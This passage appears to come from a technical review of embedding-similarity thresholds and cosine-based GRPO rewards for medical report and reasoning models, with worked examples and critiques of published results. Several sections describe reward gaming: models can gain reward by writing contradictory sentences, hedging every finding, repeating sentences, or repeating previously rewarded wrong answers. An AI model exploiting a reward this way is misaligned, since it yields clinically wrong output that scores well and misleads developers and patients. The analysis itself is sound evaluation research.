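*New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge, 2025) shows most clearly the effect of changing only the encoder. The researchers wanted to know whether outsiders could use language models to reproduce confidential medical exam questions. Three models used public information to write questions on four topics, and GPT-4o also wrote questions using the exam board's confidential guidance. For each of the 12 combinations of model and topic, the researchers averaged the cosines between the two sets of questions, and counted 0.65 or more as high similarity.

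Of the 12 averages the paper lists, three reached 0.65 with BioBERT and nine did with PubMedBERT (the paper's text gives slightly different counts). The exam board would therefore see a limited problem with one encoder and a widespread one with the other, on the same questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that PubMedBERT is more sensitive to clinical language. That may be true, but nobody rated how similar the questions were, so we can't tell from the data which encoder's scores were more accurate.

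Subtracting a constant from one encoder's scores wouldn't fix this. For questions about immunisation, the two encoders gave nearly the same averages, all between 0.42 and 0.47. For high blood pressure, BioBERT's averages were between 0.64 and 0.77, and PubMedBERT's were between 0.84 and 0.87.

A threshold may not transfer to another kind of text, even with the same encoder. The exam study and RealICU used the same version of PubMedBERT. Only three of RealICU's 50 true matches scored 0.8 or more, yet sets of exam questions on high blood pressure averaged above 0.8. RealICU's threshold of 0.5 would count a typical pair of these questions as a match. Some of the questions may have been near-copies, but long texts on one narrow topic also share a lot of vocabulary.

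Suitable cosine thresholds also differ between encoders outside medicine. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) calibrated a separate threshold for each encoder to compare pieces of program code, and the highest was 1.73 times the lowest. Tacheny found that converting each encoder's cosines into human ratings first allows a single threshold to give nearly the same precision with every encoder.

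### Errors above the threshold

One of the wrong extractions in Koneru and colleagues' study had a cosine of 0.875 with the expert's annotation. The expert had marked the hypothesis that the presence of an alternative option produces "a competing, covert influence on participants". The model extracted a hypothesis about why people respond to political conspiracy statements by doing the opposite. Both hypotheses mention competing covert influences, but they make different predictions. The threshold of 0.89 rejects this error by only 0.015, and a threshold of 0.85 would have accepted it.

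Some errors pass any threshold a researcher is likely to choose. Frias found thresholds of 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 in existing software. The reversed study-drug instruction described earlier has a cosine of 0.96, so it would pass them all. Frias also tested these thresholds with several encoders on two tasks, using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true matches accepted and the share of non-matches rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. The 90 results ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

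The main difficulty was that the best threshold depended on the wording. It typically differed by 0.26 between rewrites that stayed close to the original wording and those that didn't, and the software cannot detect which kind it has been given. Frias built the test around changes that reverse the meaning, so these figures are worse than a typical application would see. Figures from RealICU's calibration set are probably better than typical, and most clinical comparisons are likely to fall between the two.

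### How to calibrate a threshold

A sound calibration has to reproduce the conditions in which researchers will use the threshold:

1. **Define a match.** Clinicians need to agree on which differences matter for the decision at hand, such as whether "give oxygen" matches "give oxygen to reach 95%". At least two of them should label each pair, so that their disagreements are visible.
2. **Fix the encoder.** The calibration should use the same version of the encoder, and the same type and length of text, as the evaluation. Changing any of these requires a new calibration.
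3. **Use realistic pairs.** The pairs should come from real model outputs and their references, including the plausible mistakes. If the set contains extra true matches to make labelling efficient, the researchers should recalculate precision for the base rate they expect in use.
4. **Add hard negatives.** These are non-matches that look like matches, such as the same drug with a different dose. Koneru and colleagues found hard negatives for training a search model by taking the most similar paragraph elsewhere in the same paper. They discarded candidates with a sentence scoring above 0.89, in case these were correct paraphrases. In a calibration set, an expert should label such candidates instead, because they may include exactly the errors that the threshold accepts.
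5. **Test on new pairs.** One set of patients should serve for choosing the threshold and another for measuring its performance. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) does this for duplicate questions, choosing 0.80 on a validation set and then examining the scores on a separate test set. If no threshold works well on the new pairs, a different encoder is more likely to help than further tuning. In Frias's experiments, the choice of encoder mattered far more than the way of setting the threshold.
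6. **Report the uncertainty.** If the rule accepts none of n non-matches, the 95% limit on its false-match rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 non-matches without an error. Keeping the chance of a spurious match in ten comparisons below 5% takes about 600.
7. **Test the whole procedure.** Researchers can score each model's list against the references for a different patient, which gives a direct estimate of how often best-of-many matching succeeds by accident. Some of these matches will be genuine, because many intensive-care patients need the same treatment, so a clinician should check a sample of them.

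## Reward designs built on embedding similarity

A training reward can be the cosine itself, without a threshold, because GRPO only compares the drafts in a group with each other. Some researchers compute one cosine between two whole texts, while others match the texts sentence by sentence or step by step.

### The case for a similarity reward

The usual reward for a medical question is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the drafts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A reward based on cosine similarity, which engineers call dense, almost always differs between drafts. If four wrong drafts have cosines of 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.35, training can still move the model towards the one closest to the reference. But GRPO also magnifies differences that don't matter clinically.

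A reward for the final answer also gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Experts could label every reasoning step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. A similarity reward needs only one reference explanation per question.

The speed and cost of scoring also matter. In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 10,500 medical questions with 16 answers to each, so a single pass produced about 168,000 answers to score. Pappone and colleagues describe an encoder as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than a language model acting as judge. The saving on the whole training run is much smaller, because the model being trained still has to write all the answers.

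The last argument is that embeddings tolerate paraphrase, so the model doesn't have to reuse the reference's vocabulary.

### One cosine for the whole text

The simplest design uses the cosine between the generated text and the reference as the reward. Nicolson and colleagues did this in 2023 with CXR-BERT, before GRPO existed. Their algorithm, self-critical sequence training, has the model write two reports for each X-ray. It writes one by always choosing the most probable next word, and this report serves as the baseline. It writes the other by sampling words at random according to their probabilities. If r is the cosine with the radiologist's report, the training signal is

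r(sampled report) − r(baseline report)

A positive difference makes the sampled report more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

The table applies this rule to the altered pneumonia sentences from Nicolson and colleagues. The baseline sentence is assumed to leave out the location, which gives it a CXR-BERT reward of 0.78 and a RadGraph reward of 0.5.

| Sampled sentence | CXR-BERT reward | Minus baseline | RadGraph reward | Minus baseline |
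|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 0.99 | +0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong lobe | 0.92 | +0.14 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| Wrong disease | 0.86 | +0.08 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| Unrelated sentence | −0.03 | −0.81 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

As in the GRPO example, the CXR-BERT reward scores both errors above an incomplete sentence, but it scores the correct paraphrase highest. The RadGraph reward is worse in this example because it encourages both errors and gives no credit for the paraphrase.

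Nicolson and colleagues trained on about 125,000 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR and compared the CXR-BERT reward with five others. As expected, the CXR-BERT and RadGraph rewards each came first on their own metric. CheXbert F1 is a fairer test between these two because neither reward uses it, and the CXR-BERT reward scored highest on it. The finished model reached a CheXbert F1 of 0.357, compared with 0.311 for the strongest earlier model in the comparison. That earlier model scored higher on RadGraph (0.320 against 0.272) after training on a reward similar to RadGraph. The new model also had the advantage of access to the patient's previous report, which the earlier model lacked.

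The pneumonia sentence comes from a real report, and Nicolson and colleagues show what their trained model wrote for the same X-ray. The model's report placed a consolidation in the right middle lobe, while the radiologist had placed it in the right lower lobe. The reward scores this error at 0.92. The model's report also described the left lung as clear, although the radiologist had seen a second opacity there. Two models trained in other ways also did badly on this X-ray, so the reward may not have caused the mistakes, but it would have done little to discourage naming the wrong lobe.

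In some training runs, the CXR-BERT reward also made the reports moderately more repetitive. Nicolson and colleagues planned to add a penalty to prevent this. They left evaluation by radiologists to future work.

Pappone and colleagues modified the cosine to train a model that explains answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Their encoder, Qwen3-0.6B, gave nearly all explanations high cosines with each other. They therefore averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen explanations and subtracted each draft's similarity to this average:

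reward = 4 × [cos(draft, reference) − cos(draft, average)]

A draft whose cosine similarity is 0.85 with the tutor's explanation and 0.65 with the average gets a reward of 4 × (0.85 − 0.65), or 0.8. The factor of 4 spreads these rewards over roughly 0 to 1. The total reward also includes up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section.

Subtracting a fixed number would change nothing in GRPO, but the cosine with the average differs from draft to draft. Another draft whose cosine is 0.85 with the reference but 0.75 with the average would get only 0.4, so the formula discourages generic explanations.

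It also means a perfect copy of the reference doesn't necessarily get the highest reward. Suppose the tutor's reference explanation has a cosine of 0.75 with the average. A copy of it gets 4 × (1 − 0.75), or 1.0, while a draft with a cosine of 0.90 with the reference and 0.60 with the average gets 4 × (0.90 − 0.60), or 1.2. Training can therefore favour explanations that are less typical than the tutor's, whether or not they are better. MRG-R1 instead reshapes the cosine with a margin, and ARMed, a method for open-ended medical questions, uses an adaptive threshold.

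Pappone and colleagues compared the trained models using Elo ratings, which turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into scores on a single scale. The model trained with the cosine reward scored 1554, compared with 1507 for a ROUGE reward, 1481 for a language-model judge and 1467 for the baseline model. On the standard Elo scale, the lead over ROUGE corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Adding ROUGE to the cosine reward lowered the rating slightly, to 1542.

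The choice of reward hardly affected accuracy, which was 0.581 with the cosine reward and 0.580 with both ROUGE and the language-model judge, up from 0.465 for the baseline. The cosine reward's advantage therefore lies in how the explanations read, as judged by three language models. No tutors or clinicians took part, and the questions covered logic, mathematics and physics rather than medicine. Explanations in these subjects often depend on a sign or a number, and a single cosine for the whole text can easily miss an error in either.

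Both designs compare each draft with one reference, although a question may have several good explanations. Lu and colleagues addressed this by collecting about five reference explanations per question and using the best match:

semantic reward = max over references of cos(reference, draft)

A draft that reasons from the symptoms and one that rules out the alternatives can both score well if the references include both approaches. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the references, and DeepSeek-V3 graded them and kept only those with full marks. BGE-M3, a general-purpose encoder, produced the embeddings.

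The semantic reward was one of three terms for the quality of the reasoning. The second measured how many medical entities and relations the draft shared with a reference, and the third compared chains of these relations, such as a symptom leading to a diagnosis and then to a treatment. The full method averaged 56.03 on medical benchmarks with a model called Qwen2.5-7B. Lu and colleagues then removed each term in turn:

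| Term removed | Average score | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.03 | – |
| Semantic similarity | 54.79 | 2.21% |
| Chains of relations | 54.33 | 3.03% |
| Entities and relations | 52.58 | 6.16% |

The similarity term contributed something the other two terms didn't, but it was the least important of the three. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the benchmark answers, so the same model helped train and test the system. Like the other whole-text designs, the semantic reward can miss a wrong dose or a missing "not".

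### Matching sentences when the answer is right

Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, used a model that decides whether a scan suits a patient's condition. They compared its explanations, sentence by sentence, with reference claims and gave credit only if the final answer was correct. The claims came from American College of Radiology guidelines, which rate each procedure as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate, and give the experts' reasons. A language model condensed these reasons into short factual claims, with human oversight.

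If the reference has N sentences, the reward is

R = [answer correct] × (1/N) × Σ_i max_j cos(reference sentence i, draft sentence j)

The bracket is 1 if the model's rating is correct and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the highest cosine between each reference sentence and any sentence in the draft, then averages these values.

Take a low-risk child with a minor head injury. Suppose the reference gives three reasons why a CT scan is usually not appropriate:

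1. Serious brain injury is very unlikely in low-risk children.
2. CT exposes the child to radiation.
3. Observation is a safe alternative to CT.

The model chooses the right rating and writes two sentences, one about the low risk and one about radiation. The cosines below are invented.

| Reference sentence | Draft: low risk | Draft: radiation | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low risk | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
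| 2. Radiation | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3. Observation | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The reward is (0.90 + 0.84 + 0.36)/3 = 0.70. With the wrong rating, it would be 0.

Suppose the model now adds "Observation is not a safe alternative to CT", which contradicts the third reason. The wording is almost identical to the reference sentence, so the cosine between them might be 0.96. The best match for the third reason rises from 0.36 to 0.96, and the reward rises to 0.90. A correct but more loosely worded sentence, with a cosine of 0.88, would have raised the reward to only 0.87.

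Adding a sentence to the draft can't lower this reward if the rating stays the same, whichever encoder is used, because the formula keeps only the highest cosine for each reference sentence. The reward measures only how much of the reference the draft covers, so it doesn't penalise contradictions, invented claims or padding.

Requiring the right answer offers some protection, since a model whose reasoning supports a scan may also recommend it. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the recommendation follows from the reasoning. The requirement also makes the reward less dense, because the rewards in a group are again all zero when every answer is wrong.

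Tziakouri and Menolascina trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. They used about 1,800 combinations of patient and procedure from 30 conditions and held back 30% for testing. MedReason-Embed is the version with the sentence-matching reward. Macro F1 in the table is the average F1 over the three ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

| Version | Evidence supplied | Reward for reasoning | Macro F1 | Entity overlap with experts | Training time |
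|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | none | 33.5% | 37.9% | 1.0 |
| Citations | yes | none | 45.6% | 61.2% | 1.2 |
| LLM Eval | yes | language-model judge | 52.7% | 65.4% | 1.8 |
| MedReason-Embed | yes | sentence matching | 51.6% | 65.5% | 1.3 |

The Citations version is the fair comparison for the sentence-matching reward because it also received summaries of the relevant research. The reward raised macro F1 by 6 points over that version and entity overlap by about 4. Supplying the summaries had already raised macro F1 by 12 points and entity overlap by 23, so most of the improvement over the baseline came from the summaries.

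The judge's 1.1-point lead was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the two rewards are equally good. The baseline took about two hours to train, so the cosine version took about 2.6 hours and the judged version 3.6. The judge had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a more capable one might have led to better reasoning while using more compute.

The benefit was smaller on four conditions that the model hadn't seen in training. When given the guidelines' own citations, the Citations version scored 40.5%, MedReason-Embed 44.5% and the judged version 46.6%. A much larger Llama model with no special training scored 51.7%.

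A language model, rather than clinicians, rated the reasoning. It gave MedReason-Embed 7.67 out of 10 for clinical relevance and medical knowledge, and the Citations version 7.28. The other measure, entity overlap, would hardly change if the reasoning included the right entities but was wrong about them. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that methods based on embeddings or language models can miss logical errors and clinical nuances.

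### Distances between sets of sentences

A reward can discourage padding if it also checks the match in the other direction, from the draft to the reference. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, did this for chest X-ray reports. They treat a report as an unordered set of sentences, because it makes no clinical difference whether the heart or the lungs come first. A general encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, gives each sentence its own vector. The distance between a generated sentence g and a reference sentence r is

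d(g, r) = (1 − cos(g, r)) / 2

For each sentence in either report, they find the distance to the closest sentence in the other report. The Chamfer distance averages these within each report, then averages the two results. If G is the set of generated sentences and R the set of reference sentences,

Chamfer = ½ × [ (1/|G|) Σ_g min_r d(g, r) + (1/|R|) Σ_r min_g d(g, r) ]

The Hausdorff distance takes the worst case in place of the averages:

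Hausdorff = max( max_g min_r d(g, r), max_r min_g d(g, r) )

The reward is 1 minus the distance. Gulluk and colleagues calculate it separately for the findings and the impression, then add the two results and a point for the correct format.

The next table shows both rewards and the sentence-matching reward for the head-injury example. The irrelevant sentence has a cosine of at most 0.24 with any reference sentence.

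| Draft | Sentence matching | 1 − Chamfer | 1 − Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct sentences | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| … plus an irrelevant sentence | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| … plus a correct third sentence | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| … plus a contradictory third sentence | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Both distances penalise the irrelevant sentence, which has no close match in the reference, but not the contradiction. Gulluk and colleagues suggest that the Hausdorff reward discourages contradictory observations as well as outliers, but it can discourage contradictions only if the encoder places them far from the sentences they contradict.

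The Chamfer distance also lets several generated sentences match the same reference sentence. If the draft repeats its sentence about low risk in almost the same words, the reward rises slightly, from 0.893 to 0.895, because the repeated sentence is a better match than the draft's average sentence. The Hausdorff reward depends only on the worst match in the report, so correcting any other sentence doesn't change the reward, and the model has less to learn from.

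Gulluk and colleagues trained three vision-language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on MIMIC-CXR and on ReXGradient, another large collection of chest X-ray reports. The table shows averages over the three models for the findings section. The "format only" rows show results from the same GRPO training without a reward for content.

| Data | Reward | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
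| ReXGradient | Format only | 0.332 | 0.239 | 0.692 |
| ReXGradient | Chamfer | 0.353 | 0.254 | 0.718 |
| ReXGradient | Hausdorff | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.699 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Format only | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chamfer | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Hausdorff | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

Most scores rose. The gains in RadGraph and CheXbert F1 are more informative than a gain in BERTScore, which also relies on embeddings and would tend to rise with the reward.

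The metrics sometimes moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. When Gulluk and colleagues trained the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on ReXGradient with the Chamfer reward, its BERTScore rose from 0.339 to 0.367 but its RadGraph F1 fell from 0.247 to 0.224. RadGraph F1 fell further in the impression section, from 0.224 to 0.160. Scores varied by only about 0.003 to 0.006 between random seeds, so these falls are unlikely to be noise. The Hausdorff reward raised the same model's RadGraph F1 in both sections.

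RadGraph F1 may have fallen because the model learned to write sentences that resemble the reference but contain fewer of the right facts, or because it only changed its wording. The rise in CheXbert F1 from 0.705 to 0.734 fits the second explanation better, although CheXbert F1 doesn't measure details such as which side a finding is on. A radiologist could settle the question by reading the reports, but the comparison uses only automatic metrics.

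There are more of these conflicts in the results for MIMIC-CXR impressions. The Hausdorff reward raised average CheXbert F1 from 0.617 to 0.641 but lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.208 to 0.171. A simple exact-match reward had the highest RadGraph F1 (0.262) and the lowest CheXbert F1 (0.566). Impressions are often short stock phrases, which may be why an exact-match reward works at all.

Gulluk and colleagues also used the distances to choose among finished drafts. They had each model write five reports per X-ray and selected the one closest to a sample of training reports, which describe other patients. For GPT-4o mini, selecting by Chamfer distance instead of at random raised RadGraph F1 from 0.080 to 0.105 and CheXbert F1 from 0.688 to 0.714. These gains came from choosing more typical reports, since the selection used no information about the patient beyond the drafts. Unusual drafts are probably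 wrong more often, so this is a sensible way to filter them, but it also favours routine reports over correct descriptions of rare findings.

### Steps in order

Reasoning has an order, unlike a list of findings. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) accounts for this order in its reward for answering questions about medical images. It uses the same encoder as *SDR* but keeps the reasoning steps and the final answer in sequence.

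To compare two sequences, they used dynamic time warping, a method for aligning sequences that progress at different speeds, such as two recordings of the same word. The alignment starts by pairing the first steps and ends by pairing the last ones. In between, it moves forward one step in either sequence or in both, and it never goes back. Each pair costs the distance between its two vectors, and the method finds the alignment with the lowest total cost, written DTW. With m steps in the reference, the reward is

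R = exp(−DTW / m)

Suppose the reference and the draft each have three steps, with a distance of 0.3 between corresponding steps and 1.2 between any others. If the steps are in the same order, the total distance is 0.9 and the reward is exp(−0.3), or 0.74. If the draft swaps its first two steps, the alignment with the smallest total distance has 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.7, and the reward falls to exp(−0.9), or 0.41. The Chamfer distance would be the same for both drafts.

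This penalty makes sense if the second step depends on the first, but less sense for steps like "the lungs are clear" and "the heart is enlarged", which can come in either order.

Every step in the draft has to pair with something in the reference, so padding usually lowers the reward. A contradiction still lowers the reward only slightly if its wording is close to the reference's.

Gulluk and Gevaert trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and tested it on six sets of medical image questions. The table shows the average accuracy of the final answers.

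| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.598 |
| GRPO, format reward | 0.594 |
| GRPO, format and exact-match rewards | 0.659 |
| GRPO, format, exact-match and time-warping rewards | 0.689 |

Adding the time-warping reward raised accuracy on all six sets, by 0.011 to 0.046. This is better evidence than a rise in BERTScore, because accuracy measures whether answers are correct rather than how similar the text is. It suggests that imitating the reference reasoning helps the model reach the right answer, at least when a separate reward scores that answer.

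The experiment doesn't show that the order of the steps matters, because it doesn't include an unordered reward such as the Chamfer distance. Gulluk and Gevaert also tried Needleman–Wunsch alignment, a method from genetics, and it did almost as well, with an average BERTScore of 0.876 compared with 0.881, but both methods take order into account.

The reference reasoning is also less reliable than an expert's. Two vision-language models wrote it, and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, checked it without seeing the images. In one example, the correct answer is a herniation of the right upper lobe, but the reference reasoning describes the lower part of the right lung as displaced. A model that reproduced this mistake would get a higher reward than one that described the scan correctly. Gulluk and Gevaert's accuracy scores wouldn't reveal the problem because they cover only the final answers,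 and the paper includes no clinicians' ratings of the reasoning.

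## Margins and adaptive thresholds inside a reward

Raw cosine similarity gives some reward to almost every draft, including drafts that resemble the reference only in subject and style. Two medical systems adjust the score before training on it. MRG-R1, which writes chest X-ray reports, subtracts a fixed margin and gives no reward below it. ARMed, which answers open-ended questions about medical images, uses a threshold that adjusts as the model changes.

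### Cosines between lists of labels

The cosine in MRG-R1 does not compare sentence embeddings. Wang and colleagues run CheXbert on the generated report and on the radiologist's report, then turn the labels for 13 findings into numbers:

- present: +1
- uncertain: +1
- absent: −1
- not mentioned: 0

They drop the fourteenth label, "No Finding", because it mostly restates the other 13 and depends on reporting style.

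Each report becomes a vector of 13 numbers with known meanings. Pneumothorax has its own axis, on which "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" point in opposite directions. If CheXbert labels both reports correctly, a paraphrase gets the same vector and a negation gets a different one. Sentence embeddings don't guarantee either result.

The reward is

reward = max( (cos − m) / (1 − m), 0 )

where m is the margin. A cosine of m or less earns nothing, a cosine of 1 earns 1, and the reward rises in a straight line between them. The purpose is to ignore weak, incidental agreement. In the total reward, this term has a weight of 0.75, and a reward for putting the reasoning and the report in the right format has a weight of 0.25.

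Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't capture the exact location of a finding, the placement of tubes and other devices, or change over time. For example, changing a pneumothorax's location from the left lung to the right leaves the vector unchanged.

"Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" also get the same vector. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a radiologist who hedges is still flagging something that needs attention. But the model can then hedge every positive finding without losing reward. Because the reward scores hedged and definite findings alike, the model can't have learned when to hedge from it, although Wang and colleagues credit the reward's design for the model's careful wording of uncertain findings.

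### What a margin of 0.5 would do

Wang and colleagues give no value for m, so the examples here assume 0.5 purely for illustration.

Suppose the radiologist reports three findings as present, and the draft reports two of them as present and the third as absent. The vectors are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Their cosine is about 0.33, which is below the margin, so the reward is zero.

Suppose the radiologist reports a pneumothorax and rules out ten other findings, while the draft rules out all eleven. The cosine is (10 − 1)/11, or 0.82, and the reward is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.64. The margin fails to remove this spurious match, since the draft denies the only abnormality on the X-ray and still gets almost two thirds of the maximum reward.

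If both reports mention the same n findings and disagree about k of them, the cosine is 1 − 2k/n. With a margin of 0.5, the reward is 1 − 4k/n, or 0 if that is negative. One reversed finding therefore lowers the reward from 1 to 0 when the reports mention four findings, but only to 0.69 when they mention all 13. The penalty depends on how many findings the reports mention, regardless of how dangerous the mistake is.

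The table compares four drafts for the X-ray with the pneumothorax.

| Draft | Cosine | Reward with m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the pneumothorax, rules out the other ten | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omits the pneumothorax, rules out the other ten | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Rules out the pneumothorax and the other ten | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Reports the pneumothorax and nothing else | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The last draft reports the abnormality but gets no reward, while both drafts that miss it get high rewards. No margin can fix this, because the formula never reverses the order of two cosines. Removing the reward for denying the pneumothorax would require a margin of at least 0.82. With that margin, a draft that reported two of three abnormalities and omitted the third would also get no reward, since its cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.816.

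Dropping "No Finding" also means that if a radiologist's report mentions none of the 13 findings, its vector is all zeros and its cosine with every draft is 0. With a positive margin, no draft then receives any clinical reward, so the model learns only the format from that X-ray.

### Gains that don't isolate the margin

Wang and colleagues compared their reward with one based directly on the CheXbert F1 between the two reports. The table shows the CheXbert F1 of the trained models' reports, out of 100.

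| Reward | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 26.58 | 29.67 |
| CheXbert F1 | 29.69 | 44.81 |
| CheXbert F1 and format | 29.50 | 51.35 |
| Margin cosine | 38.67 | 49.66 |
| Margin cosine and format | 40.39 | 51.88 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the margin cosine led by 9.0 points without the format reward and by 10.9 points with it. Without the format reward, the whole gain came from recall, which rose from 25.08 to 44.69 while precision barely changed. On IU X-Ray, the margin cosine led by 4.9 points without the format reward and by only 0.5 with it.

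CheXbert supplies both the training reward and the test score here, which inflates the results for both kinds of reward. The F1 reward was closest to the test metric, so it is surprising that it did worse than the cosine reward. A likely reason is that F1 is a crude score for a single report. If it counts only positive findings and the X-ray has one, every draft that misses the finding scores 0. The model learns nothing from a group of four such drafts, whereas the cosine still distinguishes them by which findings they rule out.

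That explanation doesn't involve the margin. The cosine reward also differs from the F1 reward in giving credit for negative findings, treating uncertain findings as present and dropping "No Finding". The ablation doesn't test the same cosine reward without the margin, so it can't show what effect the margin had.

The reward also does not put MRG-R1 clearly ahead of other models. Its F1 on MIMIC-CXR is 40.39, slightly below the 41.08 that Wang and colleagues measured for MedGemma-4B, a general medical model that may have had broader training data. Radiologists did not assess the reports.

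### A threshold that moves

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement for Open-ended Medical Reasoning via Semantic-Guided Reward Collapse Mitigation*, do use text embeddings. Their method, ARMed, trains the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each question. Its reward has three parts:

- word overlap with the reference answer, from single-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE (weight 0.4)
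- semantic similarity (weight 0.4)
- correct format (weight 0.2)

The semantic part is 80% cosine similarity, from a BioBERT encoder fine-tuned to compare sentences, and 20% BERTScore, from PubMedBERT.

During training, the raw BERTScore averaged 0.986 and the raw cosine 0.903, with standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.045. (The paper calls these variances, but a score with a mean of 0.986 and a maximum of 1 can't have a variance as high as 0.029.) High scores were evidently easy to get. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the model's answers before training had an average cosine of 0.85 but a BLEU score of only 5.3 out of 100.

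Liu and colleagues call this crowding "reward collapse". Their remedy treats BERTScore and the cosine separately, and works as follows:

1. The program stores up to 2,000 recent scores, ignoring any below 80% of the current threshold T.
2. It takes the median of the stored scores as its target.
3. It moves T towards the target by at most 0.01 per step.
4. It measures how far each score r is from the threshold, x = (r − T)/(1 − T), and limits x to between −1 and 1.
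5. It converts x into a reward, 0.5 × [1 + tanh(αx)], where α is 5 above the threshold and 2 below it.

The tanh function is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A score at the threshold earns a reward of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.90, a cosine of 0.92 earns a reward of 0.88, and one of 0.88 earns 0.31. When the model improves, the median rises and the same cosine earns less.

The reshaped BERTScore averaged 0.648 with a standard deviation of 0.104, and the reshaped cosine averaged 0.514 with a standard deviation of 0.112. These figures cover all the answers in training. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, and the spread within those groups may have changed by a different amount.

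The finished model averaged 82.42 on three test sets of the same kind as its training data, compared with 77.92 for GRPO with the raw semantic reward. On three unfamiliar sets, the averages were 43.15 and 41.99. But the finished model had also gone through an extra stage, in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for a varied selection of questions and then repeated the reinforcement learning. They added this stage because the model tended to repeat types of answer that had earned high rewards before, even when those answers were wrong.

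Their ablation separates the extra stage from the reward. It averages results on four of the test sets.

| Reward for content | Without extra fine-tuning | With extra fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 68.99 | 72.05 |
| Word overlap and raw semantic reward | 70.29 | 72.34 |
| Word overlap and adaptive semantic reward | 70.49 | 73.72 |

With the extra fine-tuning, the raw semantic reward added 0.29 points and making it adaptive added a further 1.38. This fits the claim that the raw scores were too close together to be useful. But without the extra fine-tuning, the raw reward added 1.30 points and making it adaptive added 0.20.

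These averages consist mostly of BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and cosine similarity, which also make up the reward. Two of the four test sets are multiple-choice and use accuracy instead. Without extra fine-tuning, average accuracy on those two was 34.4% with the raw reward and 34.1% with the adaptive one. With extra fine-tuning, it was 34.5% with the raw reward and 35.5% with the adaptive one. Each set has about 2,000 questions, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The adaptive threshold may help, but the evidence is weak.

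### Whether narrow scores weaken learning

The April 2026 version of the ARMed paper gives two explanations of why scores in a narrow range are harmful. The one in the introduction is that they lead to weak gradients, which change the model's weights only slightly. In GRPO, this is wrong if the similarity score is the only reward that differs between drafts.

Suppose every reward r in a group becomes ar + b, where a is positive. The group's mean becomes a × mean + b, and its standard deviation becomes a × std. The new advantage is

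(ar + b − a × mean − b) / (a × std) = (r − mean) / std

which is the same as the old one. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Stretching the rewards to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 gives exactly the same advantages.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states this result formally and adds that the squared advantages have the same total in every group of a given size, unless the rewards are all equal. The total varies only because of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Wang and colleagues suggest a value between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, which has no noticeable effect on rewards that differ by 0.01.

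By the same algebra, GRPO's own division cancels any increase in within-group variance that comes from dividing by 1 − m in MRG-R1. Wang and colleagues give this possible increase as one argument for the margin, because they consider it beneficial for GRPO.

Narrow scores weaken learning in algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, only subtracts the group's mean, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the essential difference between the two methods. With Dr. GRPO, rewards of 0.90 to 0.93 give advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, while rewards of 0 to 1 give advantages between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm that Nicolson and colleagues used also depends on the scale of the reward, since it only subtracts a baseline.

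### The balance between rewards

The ARMed paper gives a better explanation in its method section. It argues that rewards with more variance overshadow a semantic reward with a narrow range, even though GRPO normalises the rewards. This can happen because ARMed adds its three rewards together before normalising.

If the total is a weighted sum of rewards R_k with weights w_k, the advantage of draft i is

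A_i = Σ_k w_k × (s_k / s) × Z_k,i

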